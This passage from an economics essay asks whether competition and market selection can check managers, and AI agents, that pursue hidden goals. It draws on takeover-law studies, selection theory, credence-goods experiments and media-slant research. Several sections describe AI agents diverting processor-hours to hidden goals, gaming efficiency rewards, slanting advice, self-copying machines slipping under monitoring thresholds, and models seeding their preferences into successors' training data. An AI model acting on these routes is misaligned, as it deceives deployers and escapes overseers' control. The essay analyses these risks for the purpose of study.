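Giroud and Mueller's results partly answer these objections. The results did not change when they left out the companies whose lobbying had produced the laws, and they found no effect in the year before a law passed. Karpoff and Wittry's draft also re-tests only the average effect, not the difference between competitive and concentrated industries. If business combination laws had no effect, something else must explain why returns fell mainly in concentrated industries. The cause could be another protection introduced at about the same time. In that case, competition would still limit slack, but the researchers would have attributed the fall in returns to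 the wrong law.

Karpoff and Wittry do not recommend abandoning takeover laws as evidence, but they suggest paying more attention to poison pill laws, as *Shadow pills, visible pill policy and firm value* (2026) does. Baker is more sceptical. In *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (2025), he used newer statistical methods and found little evidence that takeover laws reliably changed what companies did. Lawyers explain that boards already had a strong defence once courts had approved poison pills, so the laws added little.

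The iron ore and concrete studies are therefore better evidence that competition reduces slack. The takeover studies bear more directly on managers whom shareholders cannot remove, but it is less certain that the laws those studies rely on changed anything.

### Developers whose founders control the votes

Anthropic's founders have much stronger protection than any of these laws gave. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the votes, and that issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' votes.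 A business combination law delayed a hostile buyer by a few years, but someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still lose a vote against the founders.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders' share normally lets them choose the rest.

| Holder | Power | Financial stake in the shares |
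|---|---|---|
| Founders (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes most directors | None |
| Public and other Class A holders | The other 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| Mainly business partners (Class N) | No votes except where the law requires them | Yes |
| Employees other than founders (Class E) | Votes on a few matters | None |

Public shareholders could still decide a vote if most of the founders could not agree on how to use the Class F share, because its votes would then follow the split among Class A holders. The founders' special control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Neither rule lets shareholders remove founders who agree with one another. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, so investors paid about $94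 billion for shares that normally cannot outvote the founders.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors do not have to put shareholders' financial interests first and can more easily refuse a takeover. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused such a high offer because they thought Musk was the wrong owner.

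The trust is a check on the chief executive, because the directors it chooses oversee that role. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also have no financial reason to object to a project merely because it reduces profit. They might object to one that conflicts with Anthropic's public purpose, if they learn of it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support.

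Formal power over a chief executive can also fail. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after pressure from employees and investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Although employees can restrain a leader whose aims they oppose, they can also protect one they trust from a board that does not.

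Companies controlled by their founders can still perform well. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control improves performance, because the founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on keeping control. A company can also beat the market while its managers spend some of its profits on themselves.

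The founders' shares still give them a reason to care about profit. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10% of the company together. If a hidden project reduced the company's value by $1 billion, they would lose about $100 million and other shareholders would bear the rest of the loss.

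They have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Once they have done so, their own loss from the same project would be about $20 million, though they may care just as much about losses to the causes that receive the shares. Giving shares away would not reduce their votes, which come from the Class F share.

Because a takeover is ruled out, competition for customers is the most important outside check on Anthropic's managers while the company has plenty of cash. If Giroud and Mueller are right, the strength of this check depends on how competitive the market for AI models is. Mowshowitz says Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. If so, a hidden project that takes researchers or computing away from that work could hurt the company, even if today's customers notice nothing.

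### Why a strongly held aim is different

Most of this evidence concerns managers who avoid effort or let costs drift upward. Small financial incentives can often correct this behaviour, because the manager usually gains much less from it than the firm loses. For example, a manager who owns 1% of a company and could save it $20 million by haggling with suppliers would gain $200,000 from doing so. If avoiding the negotiations is worth only $50,000 to them, they will haggle.

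Now imagine that the same manager values a secret project at 30 cents for every dollar the company spends on it. A project that costs the company $20 million is worth $6 million to the manager but costs them only $200,000. In general, a manager who owns a share *s* of the company and values each dollar of the project at *a* will continue as long as

*a* > *s* × *k*,

where *k* is the company's total loss for each dollar it spends on the project. If the company loses only the money itself, *k* is 1, and this manager would have to own at least 30% of the company before giving up the project.

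Competition can raise *k* by taking away customers when quality falls. If each diverted dollar costs the company $3 in total, a manager who owns 10% of the company becomes indifferent between continuing and stopping, but one who owns 1% still gains from continuing. Competition can stop the manager with 1% only by using up the money available for the project or threatening the company's survival.

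A manager with a strongly held aim may run an unusually efficient company even without competition, because every dollar saved on suppliers or overheads can go toward that aim. A study of such a company's wages and supplier contracts would find no evidence of a quiet life.

Giroud and Mueller looked for signs that managers used their protection to expand their companies. Capital spending, asset growth and acquisitions did not increase after the laws passed, even in less competitive industries. The study therefore does not show that competition prevents managers' pet projects. Some of the increase in overheads might have paid for such projects, but company accounts do not separate that spending from the costs of lax management.

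The threat of closure also works differently when an aim has an end point. A manager who wants a comfortable job loses it if the company closes, so the threat encourages better work. But a manager whose project will take 18 months may not mind much if the company can survive for only 24 months. If stronger competition cut the company's survival time to 12 months, the manager might reduce other spending to keep it open, or put more money into the project to finish it sooner.

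With AI agents, too, rewarding efficiency can reduce waste without affecting a hidden goal. If an agent uses 100 processor-hours on a job that needs 85 because its training never penalized long runs, the developer can probably fix this by rewarding shorter runs. Suppose another agent does the same job in 85 hours and uses the other 15 for a hidden goal. The same reward might teach it to finish the declared job in 70 hours. If the deployer still allowed 100, the agent would have 30 hours for its hidden goal instead of 15.

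## Whether markets remove firms and agents that pursue other goals

Market selection can limit hidden goals even if no manager gives one up, because firms that spend money on such goals may close while their rivals grow. It can also apply to AI agents if deployers run more copies of the ones that perform best.

### The selection argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could predict which kinds of firm would prosper without assuming that anyone maximizes profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be travelling, even though none of them planned the route. Similarly, firms whose practices happen to suit the market stay in business.

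Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that maximize their returns gain resources to expand while other firms lose resources, so economists can treat the survivors as if they were maximizing profit. If Friedman was right, a firm with a costly hidden goal should eventually disappear.

Alchian argued that a firm can survive with profits well below the maximum, as long as they are positive and the firm does better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". A developer that diverts 10% of its spending to other goals can therefore last indefinitely if its rivals waste as much.

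Luck can also keep a firm alive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So a firm's long life is weak evidence that it is well run, unless we know how many similar firms started out. A hidden goal that adds 2% to an AI developer's costs may affect its survival much less than whether its next big training run succeeds.

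The economist Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that Friedman had taken the mechanism for granted. Selection favours profitable practices only if firms keep using them and spend the profits on expanding. A well-run company does not displace its competitors if its owners spend all its profits on themselves. Winter also pointed out that markets select only on how firms behave in the conditions that actually arise. Two developers that behave identically today earn the same profits, even if one would turn against its customers in a crisis.

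Friedman's argument fits AI agents better than firms in some respects, because a copy of a model behaves much like the original and a deployer can start hundreds of copies in an afternoon. But Winter's point about untested conditions applies to agents as much as to firms.

### Why the survivors may not maximize profit

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average, and the firm fails when its capital reserve runs out. Each extra dollar in the reserve is worth less than the one before, so an owner who maximizes the value of payouts withdraws everything above a certain level. A long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust a reserve capped in this way, so the firm is certain to fail. A firm that pays out less than its average earnings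 can keep building its reserve and has some chance of never failing. After enough time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit.

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and its owner discounts future payouts at 5% a year. Dutta and Radner's formulas imply that a profit-maximizing owner would cap the reserve at about 84. Starting from there, the firm would last about 120 years on average. Now take a second firm with the same earnings and starting reserve that pays its investors a steady 6 a year. If it adds *μ* a year to its reserve on average, its chance of never failing is

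1 − exp(−2 × *μ* × 84 / 20²).

| Yearly spending on a hidden goal | Average yearly addition to reserve | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81% |
| 1 | 3 | 72% |
| 3 | 1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

The second firm can outlast a profit maximizer because it saves more, and spending on a hidden goal uses up those savings. Dutta and Radner's result therefore shows that a firm can survive without maximizing profit, but a firm that spends what it could have saved gets no such advantage. The result also describes a very long run, since an average life of 120 years is much longer than the AI industry has existed.

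Investors do not necessarily stop a firm from pursuing other goals, because a firm that can earn more than they require can spend the difference on those goals. Only firms that can barely attract funding have to maximize profit. Dutta and Radner found that Friedman's argument that markets remove firms that don't maximize profit holds in their model only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then never accept less than the best possible return.

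Firms are rarely that easy to copy, but AI agents can come close. If one model does a job for 5% less than the others, a deployer can switch all its agents to that model, as long as there is enough computing capacity. Selection could therefore work faster on agents than on the developers that sell them. But every new copy also carries any hidden goal the model has.

Dutta and Radner's model leaves out takeovers, which could threaten a manager who builds up a large reserve. In *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found that selection does favour profit-maximizing firms, although the market still does not behave in the long run as standard theory predicts. Dutta and Radner attribute their different result to how owners withdraw money, so theory alone does not settle which firms last longest.

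### Employers who discriminate

Researchers can test the argument by studying discrimination in hiring, where they can identify firms that seem to pursue a costly aim and check how long they survive. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker described prejudice as something employers pay for. In his model, an employer prejudiced against women behaves as if a woman's wage, *w*, were *w*(1 + *d*), where *d* measures the strength of the prejudice.

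Suppose men and women do equally good work, but a man costs 100 to employ and a woman costs 80. An employer with a *d* of 0.5 acts as if a woman cost 120, so they hire a man and pay 20 more than necessary. An employer with a *d* of 0.1 acts as if a woman cost 88 and hires her. In a competitive market, the first employer's higher costs should eventually put the firm out of business.

Weber and Zulehner (2014), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, tested this prediction on start-up firms in Austria. They treated a low share of female employees, relative to the firm's industry, as a sign of prejudice. In an earlier version of the paper, Weber and Zulehner (2009) report that firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a median share. Firms with the highest shares survived about as long as those with a median share. The most discriminatory firms that stayed open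 hired more women over time, so the market seems to have removed some discriminatory employers and changed the behaviour of others. However, the share of women is an indirect measure of prejudice, since some firms may have had few female applicants.

Pager (2016) presents more direct evidence in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* She used an audit study, in which testers with similar qualifications but different races apply for the same jobs, and checked which employers were still in business six years later. According to The American Conservative's *Do Businesses Pay a Price for Racial Discrimination?*, nearly a quarter of the employers had discriminated, and just over a third of those had closed, more than double the rate among the others. The difference remained after Pager allowed for industry, size and sales. She cautions that employers who discriminate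 may also make other bad decisions, which could explain some of the closures.

Even if discrimination caused the whole difference in closure rates, selection was slow. If a quarter of employers discriminate, and a third of them close within six years compared with a sixth of the others, the share of discriminators among the remaining firms falls only from 25% to 21%. At that rate, the share would take about 23 years to halve, and longer if new firms with prejudiced owners kept opening. Backus's study of concrete plants also found no sign that competition worked mainly by closing weak plants.

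Competition would put even less pressure on a firm to drop a hidden goal that costs less than discrimination. Some goals cost the firm nothing because customers share them. If customers prefer to deal with men, an employer who refuses to hire women may gain business, and competition will not remove the discrimination.

### When another goal raises profit

In some markets, a firm can earn more by having a manager who wants something other than profit, which economists call strategic delegation. John Vickers (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), showed that owners can benefit from a manager who cares about sales as well as profit, provided that rivals know this.

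Suppose two developers sell the same service, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If one sells *q* units and the other sells *r*, the first earns *q*(12 − *q* − *r*), which is highest when *q* is half of 12 − *r*. If both maximize profit, each sells 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose the first developer's managers want as many people as possible to use their model, and will sell 6 units whatever the rival does. A rival that knows this earns the most by selling only 3.

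| Situation | First developer's output | Rival's output | First developer's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Rival knows the first will sell 6 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Rival does not know | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Both owners hire managers who value sales | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The first developer gains only because its rival sells less. If the rival doesn't know about the managers' aim, it has no reason to sell less than 4, and the first developer earns 12 instead of 16.

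The rival can learn from what the developer does without discovering its aim. Suppose the rival sees the developer's high output for one quarter and then cuts its own output to 3. The developer loses 4 in the first quarter and gains 2 in each later one, so it recovers the loss after two more quarters. Recovery could take longer if demand varies a lot, since the rival may blame the low price on a weak market.

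The rival also has to believe that the high output will continue. If the rival sells 3, the first developer could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. A manager who cared only about profit would do that, so a rival that expected the cut would not stay at 3. High output is more believable from managers who really want more users, because they would choose to sell 6 anyway.

These gains are limited to aims that affect how a firm competes. A secret research project that leaves output and prices unchanged gives a rival no reason to cut its own output. The gains also shrink if the rival's owners appoint a manager who values sales too, as the last row of the table shows. Both developers then earn less than if neither manager valued sales, and customers pay lower prices. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities, owners do better with managers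 who care less about sales.

Even a secret focus on growth may help a firm survive. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that when firms have market power, a firm can outlast its rivals by giving up some profit if this reduces their profits by more. In the example, secretly selling 6 costs the first developer 4 but costs its rival 8. If each needs a profit of 10 to cover its fixed costs, only the first stays open. In a market with a few large developers, selection could therefore favour one whose managers sacrifice some profit for growth.

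### Machines that make copies of themselves

If AI systems help produce other AI systems, selection can favour a hidden goal directly. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which software decides how much of a firm's output goes to people and how much goes to new machines. Each machine installs a copy of its own software on every machine it makes. People cannot change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

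In the efficient outcome, every machine makes exactly one replacement during its life and spends the rest of its output on goods for people. Suppose an error creates a version that makes 1.01 copies. If buyers can read its software, they pay nothing for those copies, so the firm that owns the machine has no reason to supply enough electricity to make more than one. If buyers cannot tell the versions apart, the faulty one gets as much electricity as the others and gradually takes over. In the only stable outcome, machines then produce only more machines.

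Ely and Szentes are mainly interested in the case between these two, where buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with some error. Call the number of copies *h* and the error *X*, which lies between −*a* and *a*. Normal machines make one copy, so their readings never exceed 1 + *a*. Buyers treat every reading up to that limit as normal. Let *G* be the probability that the error is below a given value, and *g* its density. Even if people destroy every copy with a reading above the limit, the faulty version multiplies each generation by at least

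*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*).

A normal machine multiplies by exactly 1, so the efficient outcome is unstable if this expression exceeds 1 for some *h*. It equals 1 when *h* is 1, and its slope is

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*).

The first part of the slope is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from being caught more often. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become steadily rarer towards the limit, so that the density at the limit is zero. When *h* is only just above 1, the gain is therefore close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. A small enough deviation gains more from copying than it loses through detection, however accurate the readings are.

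The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 in either direction. A slightly faulty machine rarely exceeds this limit if errors become steadily less likely towards it, but does so much more often if all errors in the range are equally likely.

| Extra copies | Caught, if large errors are rare | Growth per generation | Caught, if all errors are equally likely | Growth per generation |
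|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 2% | 2% | 1.000 | 10% | 0.918 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 | 25% | 0.788 |

With equally likely errors, the slope at *h* = 1 is 1 − 1/(2*a*), which is negative whenever *a* is less than 0.5. Accurate monitoring would then keep the efficient outcome stable, provided people destroy every machine with an abnormal reading.

Selection can also be very slow. At a growth rate of 1.005 per generation, a faulty version that starts as one machine in a million needs about 2,800 generations to become as common as the normal one. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would need about 280,000 generations. Ely and Szentes prove which outcomes are stable but do not model how long the economy takes to reach them.

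Some of their other assumptions favour the faulty machines. Buyers are sure that every machine they see is normal, so they treat a reading just below the limit like an average one. A buyer who suspected that one machine in a thousand was faulty would pay less for a machine with a high reading. The software is also assumed to copy itself perfectly, with nobody checking or replacing it. In practice, AI models help write code and training data for later models, but developers still decide what to train and release.

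The argument also covers only goals that lead to more copies. An agent that mines cryptocurrency does not leave more descendants by doing so, but a model might if it slipped its own preferences into the training data for the next model or recommended itself when deployers asked which model to buy.

### A simulated market for AI agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested market selection on real language models. Each run began with 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. They all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

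Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free, but every token the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite it with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent. The agents never learned the market's payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds. In a third, neutral condition, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

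| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens reduced their use by about half but made nine in ten answers wrong. The model is more accurate when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder.

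The rise in accuracy in the other market is harder to attribute to selection, because accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, though that change was not statistically significant. The model may tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. If so, selection may explain only about half of the increase from 37% to 94%. Selection is a much better explanation for the collapse under token charges, where accuracy moved in the opposite direction from the neutral condition.

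Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately kept the markets simple. An agent could break even in the token market by giving a wrong answer in 100 tokens, but many real customers would stop paying for wrong answers. The experiment is therefore most relevant to work that customers rarely check. It also used only one model and one kind of task, and no market charged for both errors and tokens.

None of the agents had a hidden goal, but the experiment suggests how selection would affect one. Agents that spent extra tokens on a hidden goal would have gone bankrupt sooner in the token market. An agent that simply gave false answers would have done well there, whatever its reason. A hidden goal could spread if the prompts that produced it also shortened the answers.

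### When selection favours good conduct

Two papers from November 2026 examine when selection favours AI systems that behave well, even if nobody designed them to. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine many copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. All copies face the same environment, which rewards one of the two choices in each generation, and only the copies that made that choice leave descendants.

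Suppose that the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and good conduct 20% of the time. If all the copies always choose the task, the whole group dies out the first time conduct matters, after five generations on average. If a share *f* of the copies chooses the task, the group's long-run growth depends on

0.8 × ln *f* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* is 0.8, so selection favours a group that divides its copies in the same proportions as the rewards. But a test environment that checks only whether agents finish the task favours agents that ignore the rule, and those agents do well until they reach customers who care about conduct.

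The result also implies that selection may not eliminate misconduct. If a common evaluation system mistakenly rewards a violation 5% of the time, selection will leave about 5% of the copies committing it. This happens only because each mistake affects every copy at once. If each copy had its own evaluator, and the evaluators made mistakes independently, the group would grow fastest if every copy always followed the rule. Brennan and colleagues emphasize that an environment can teach bad behaviour just as effectively as good behaviour if its rewards are bad.

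Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI systems that give up some of their own growth to help people. Related systems can fail together, for example because they share a flaw or depend on the same data centre, and people may then restore the ones that helped them. Helping people then works like insurance, because it slows a system's growth in normal times but makes recovery more likely.

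Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and *c* the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping. Let *s* be the probability that people restore a system that helped them, and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore one that did not. Finally, let *k* be the systems' ability to restore themselves, relative to people's ability to restore them. If people give no other rewards, the share of systems that selection leads to help people is

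*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *k*) / (2*s* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative. For example, suppose that *p* is 10% and *c* is 20%.

| How accurately people choose (*s*) | Ability to recover alone (*k*) | Share that helps people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 5% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |

Selection favours helpful systems only if people can identify them fairly accurately and the systems still need people's help to recover. Rewarding helpful systems in normal times can have a stronger effect. If people identify them with 90% accuracy and helping uses the same amount of resources, a reward worth a quarter of a system's normal resources is enough for selection to favour systems that always help.

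In a market, deployers could provide that reward by paying more for agents that have behaved well. But Lo and Zhao point out that checking behaviour is costly and everyone benefits from the result, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. Strong penalties can also backfire when checks are unreliable, because systems that hide their behaviour may do better than systems that change it. In both papers, selection works against a hidden goal only to the extent that people can recognize the behaviour it causes.

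### The comparison with domestic animals

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals than like natural selection, because people control which AI systems get copied. Competition to survive and reproduce often favours selfishness and aggression in wild animals, but breeders can select for friendliness. They accept that AI could become dangerous if it "goes feral" and people lose control of this selection.

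Developers often improve AI by creating many versions of a model or prompt, testing them and keeping the best. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers this domesticated evolution because people choose the tests and decide which versions to copy. This is a good reply to Ely and Szentes, whose machines copy themselves without anyone's approval.

Critics of this view doubt that people can keep complete control. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* summarizes a study that compares AI with bacteria that evolved resistance to antibiotics. If controls on copying are imperfect, the systems that get past them are the ones that spread. The comparison is weaker while every copy needs expensive processors that a company pays for, because the company can usually see what it is running.

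Breeders can get traits they did not want, even when they fully control reproduction. People who bred pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the researchers set the payments and controlled all the copying, but charging for tokens still produced agents that got most of their answers wrong.

A developer can select against agents that use too many processor-hours if it records the hours and knows roughly how many each job needs. It cannot do the same for an agent whose biased advice gets the same test scores as honest advice. If the biased agent is also slightly cheaper to run, the developer may copy it rather than an honest one.

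## Whether customers can notice a hidden goal and switch

Customers can punish a developer only for what they notice. They see a model's price and speed immediately, and they soon learn whether its code runs. But they may never find out whether its advice was even-handed, or whether an agent needed all the processor time they were billed for.

### Goods that buyers take on trust

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a good whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying and judge wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs well after a $900 repair doesn't know whether a $200 repair would have been enough.

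Sellers of credence goods both diagnose the customer's problem and sell the solution. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways they can cheat: doing too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), doing more than is needed (overtreatment), and charging for work not done (overcharging). A model that slants its advice toward a hidden goal undertreats the user. An agent that wastes 15 processor-hours on a job overtreats its deployer, and one that diverts those hours to its own project overcharges the deployer.

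Competition may not stop garages from cutting corners. If customers cannot tell an honest garage from a dishonest one, they choose the cheaper one, and a garage that cuts corners costs less to run.

Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment with 936 people. Each buyer had either a small problem or a large one, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. One treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems. The other cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. In the basic version, sellers could give either treatment and charge either of the two prices they had posted. In other versions, sellers were liable and had to solve the problem.

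| Market | Buyers who bought | Average price paid | Large problems undertreated | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, not liable | 45% | 7.08 | 53% | 18% |
| Competing sellers, not liable | 73% | 5.35 | 73% | 13% |
| One seller, liable | 82% | 7.77 | None | 84% |
| Competing sellers, liable | 99% | 5.42 | None | 92% |

Without liability, competition cut prices by about a quarter but did not improve the service. Undertreatment rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Buyers earned an average of 1.21 a round, less than the 1.60 they would have received by staying out of the market.

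Price competition may explain this result. Buyers could compare prices, and competing sellers who were not liable charged an average of 5.73 for the expensive treatment, which cost them 6. At that price, treating a large problem honestly was unprofitable. Still, when each buyer had only one seller and sellers were not liable, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

These buyers at least learned afterwards whether the treatment had worked. Chatbot users may have to wait thirty years to learn whether the pension it recommended was a good choice, and they may never learn whether its answers about politics were good.

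### Markets of AI buyers and sellers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the same kind of market with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds, and the researchers varied the sellers' instructions.

When sellers were told to maximize their own payoff, prices fell during the first few rounds, and almost every buyer was buying by the fourth. But the sellers almost always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. When buyers could not recognize individual sellers, the market earned about $15 of a possible $24 a round. Sellers with no stated objective cheated nearly as consistently. Sellers told to care about fairness, or about the combined payoff, rarely gave buyers less treatment than they needed.

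Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds raised total earnings when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered them when sellers were self-interested. In the second case, buyers kept returning because prices were low. Together they earned $55 over the 16 rounds, but would have earned about $102 by never buying.

Buyers can sometimes judge a seller's incentives even when they cannot judge its work. Suppose a seller has to charge for the treatment it actually gives. If it charges 3 for a treatment that costs it 2, and 7 for one that costs it 6, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. The GPT-5.1 buyers ignored this clue and looked mainly for low prices. A firm that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers could therefore be easy to cheat, though other models or better instructions might give better results.

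Buyers respond strongly when they know an AI seller's objective. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment with human buyers in which human sellers could delegate their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and choose its objective. When buyers could not see the objective and no rules restrained sellers, 53% of buyers chose a self-interested AI, which tended to be the cheapest. When they could see it, only 11% did. The share choosing an AI that maximized the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%, and earnings rose from 52% to 74% of the market's potential.

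Sellers could also profit from hiding the AI's objective. Without market rules, they earned the most, 1.9 each on average, when self-interest was the only objective available for the AI and buyers did not know it. Buyers in Erlei's experiment could trust the disclosure because the experimenter provided it. In an ordinary market, it comes from the developer, who may have planted the hidden goal or may not know that the model has one.

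### What owners of news media pay for influence

News is the closest human parallel, because readers usually cannot check what a story left out, and some owners want political influence as well as profit. These owners give up some profit when they seek influence by moving away from the most profitable slant.

A newspaper loses little profit by moving slightly away from its most profitable slant. Suppose it earns $20 million a year at that slant. For small moves, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so if moving two steps away costs $1 million, moving one step costs about $250,000. An owner who values influence at all therefore has a reason to tilt the paper slightly, and competition mainly limits how far they go.

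*What Drives Media Slant?* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of more than 400 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of members of Congress, where Republicans talked about the "death tax" and Democrats about the "estate tax". Papers sold better where readers shared their politics, and readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained far less. The average paper's slant was also close to the one they estimated would be most profitable. Most owners therefore seem to have given up little profit to promote their own politics, either because they did not want to or because they would have lost too many readers.

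In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that owners had more influence. They studied local television stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a company known for its conservative commentary, bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, the ones Sinclair bought moved to the right and covered more national politics and less local politics. Their audiences shrank only slightly.

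Martin and McCrain followed the same stations before and after the sale, so their study is better evidence of what an owner can change than a comparison of newspapers with different owners. It implies that Sinclair lost few viewers by changing the coverage. Profit may have fallen even less, or risen, since one national segment can run on many stations and costs less than separate local reporting. Sinclair may therefore have made part of the change to save money.

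Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, estimated the slant that would attract the largest audience for each cable news channel. They used the fact that people watch a channel more when its number on their local cable system is low, and that this number has little to do with their politics. Fox News was further to the right than would have maximized its audience, which is consistent with an owner who gave up some viewers for influence. Where a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican share of their vote rose by about 0.3 percentage points. But a channel also earns fees from cable companies, and a smaller, more devoted audience may help it charge more, so the lost viewers may overstate how much profit the owner gave up.

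An AI developer would probably lose less money by slanting its model than a newspaper owner would by slanting a paper. Every reader gets the same newspaper, so critics can study it and tell others about its politics. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, and usually nobody else sees it. A developer with OpenAI's revenue might lose nothing if nobody noticed the slant, but it would lose about $100 million a quarter if the slant became known and drove away 1% of sales.

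### When customers reward misconduct

Competition can also create concealed harm when customers want something that hurts other people. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. A garage that illegally passes a polluting car saves the car's owner a repair bill, while other people breathe the exhaust.

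Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The state limited what garages could charge for a test, so they had little room to compete on price. The customers were happy with the service, and the garages were deceiving the regulator. Companies that test AI models for safety could behave similarly if developers choose and pay their own testers, because a strict tester may lose business to a lenient one.

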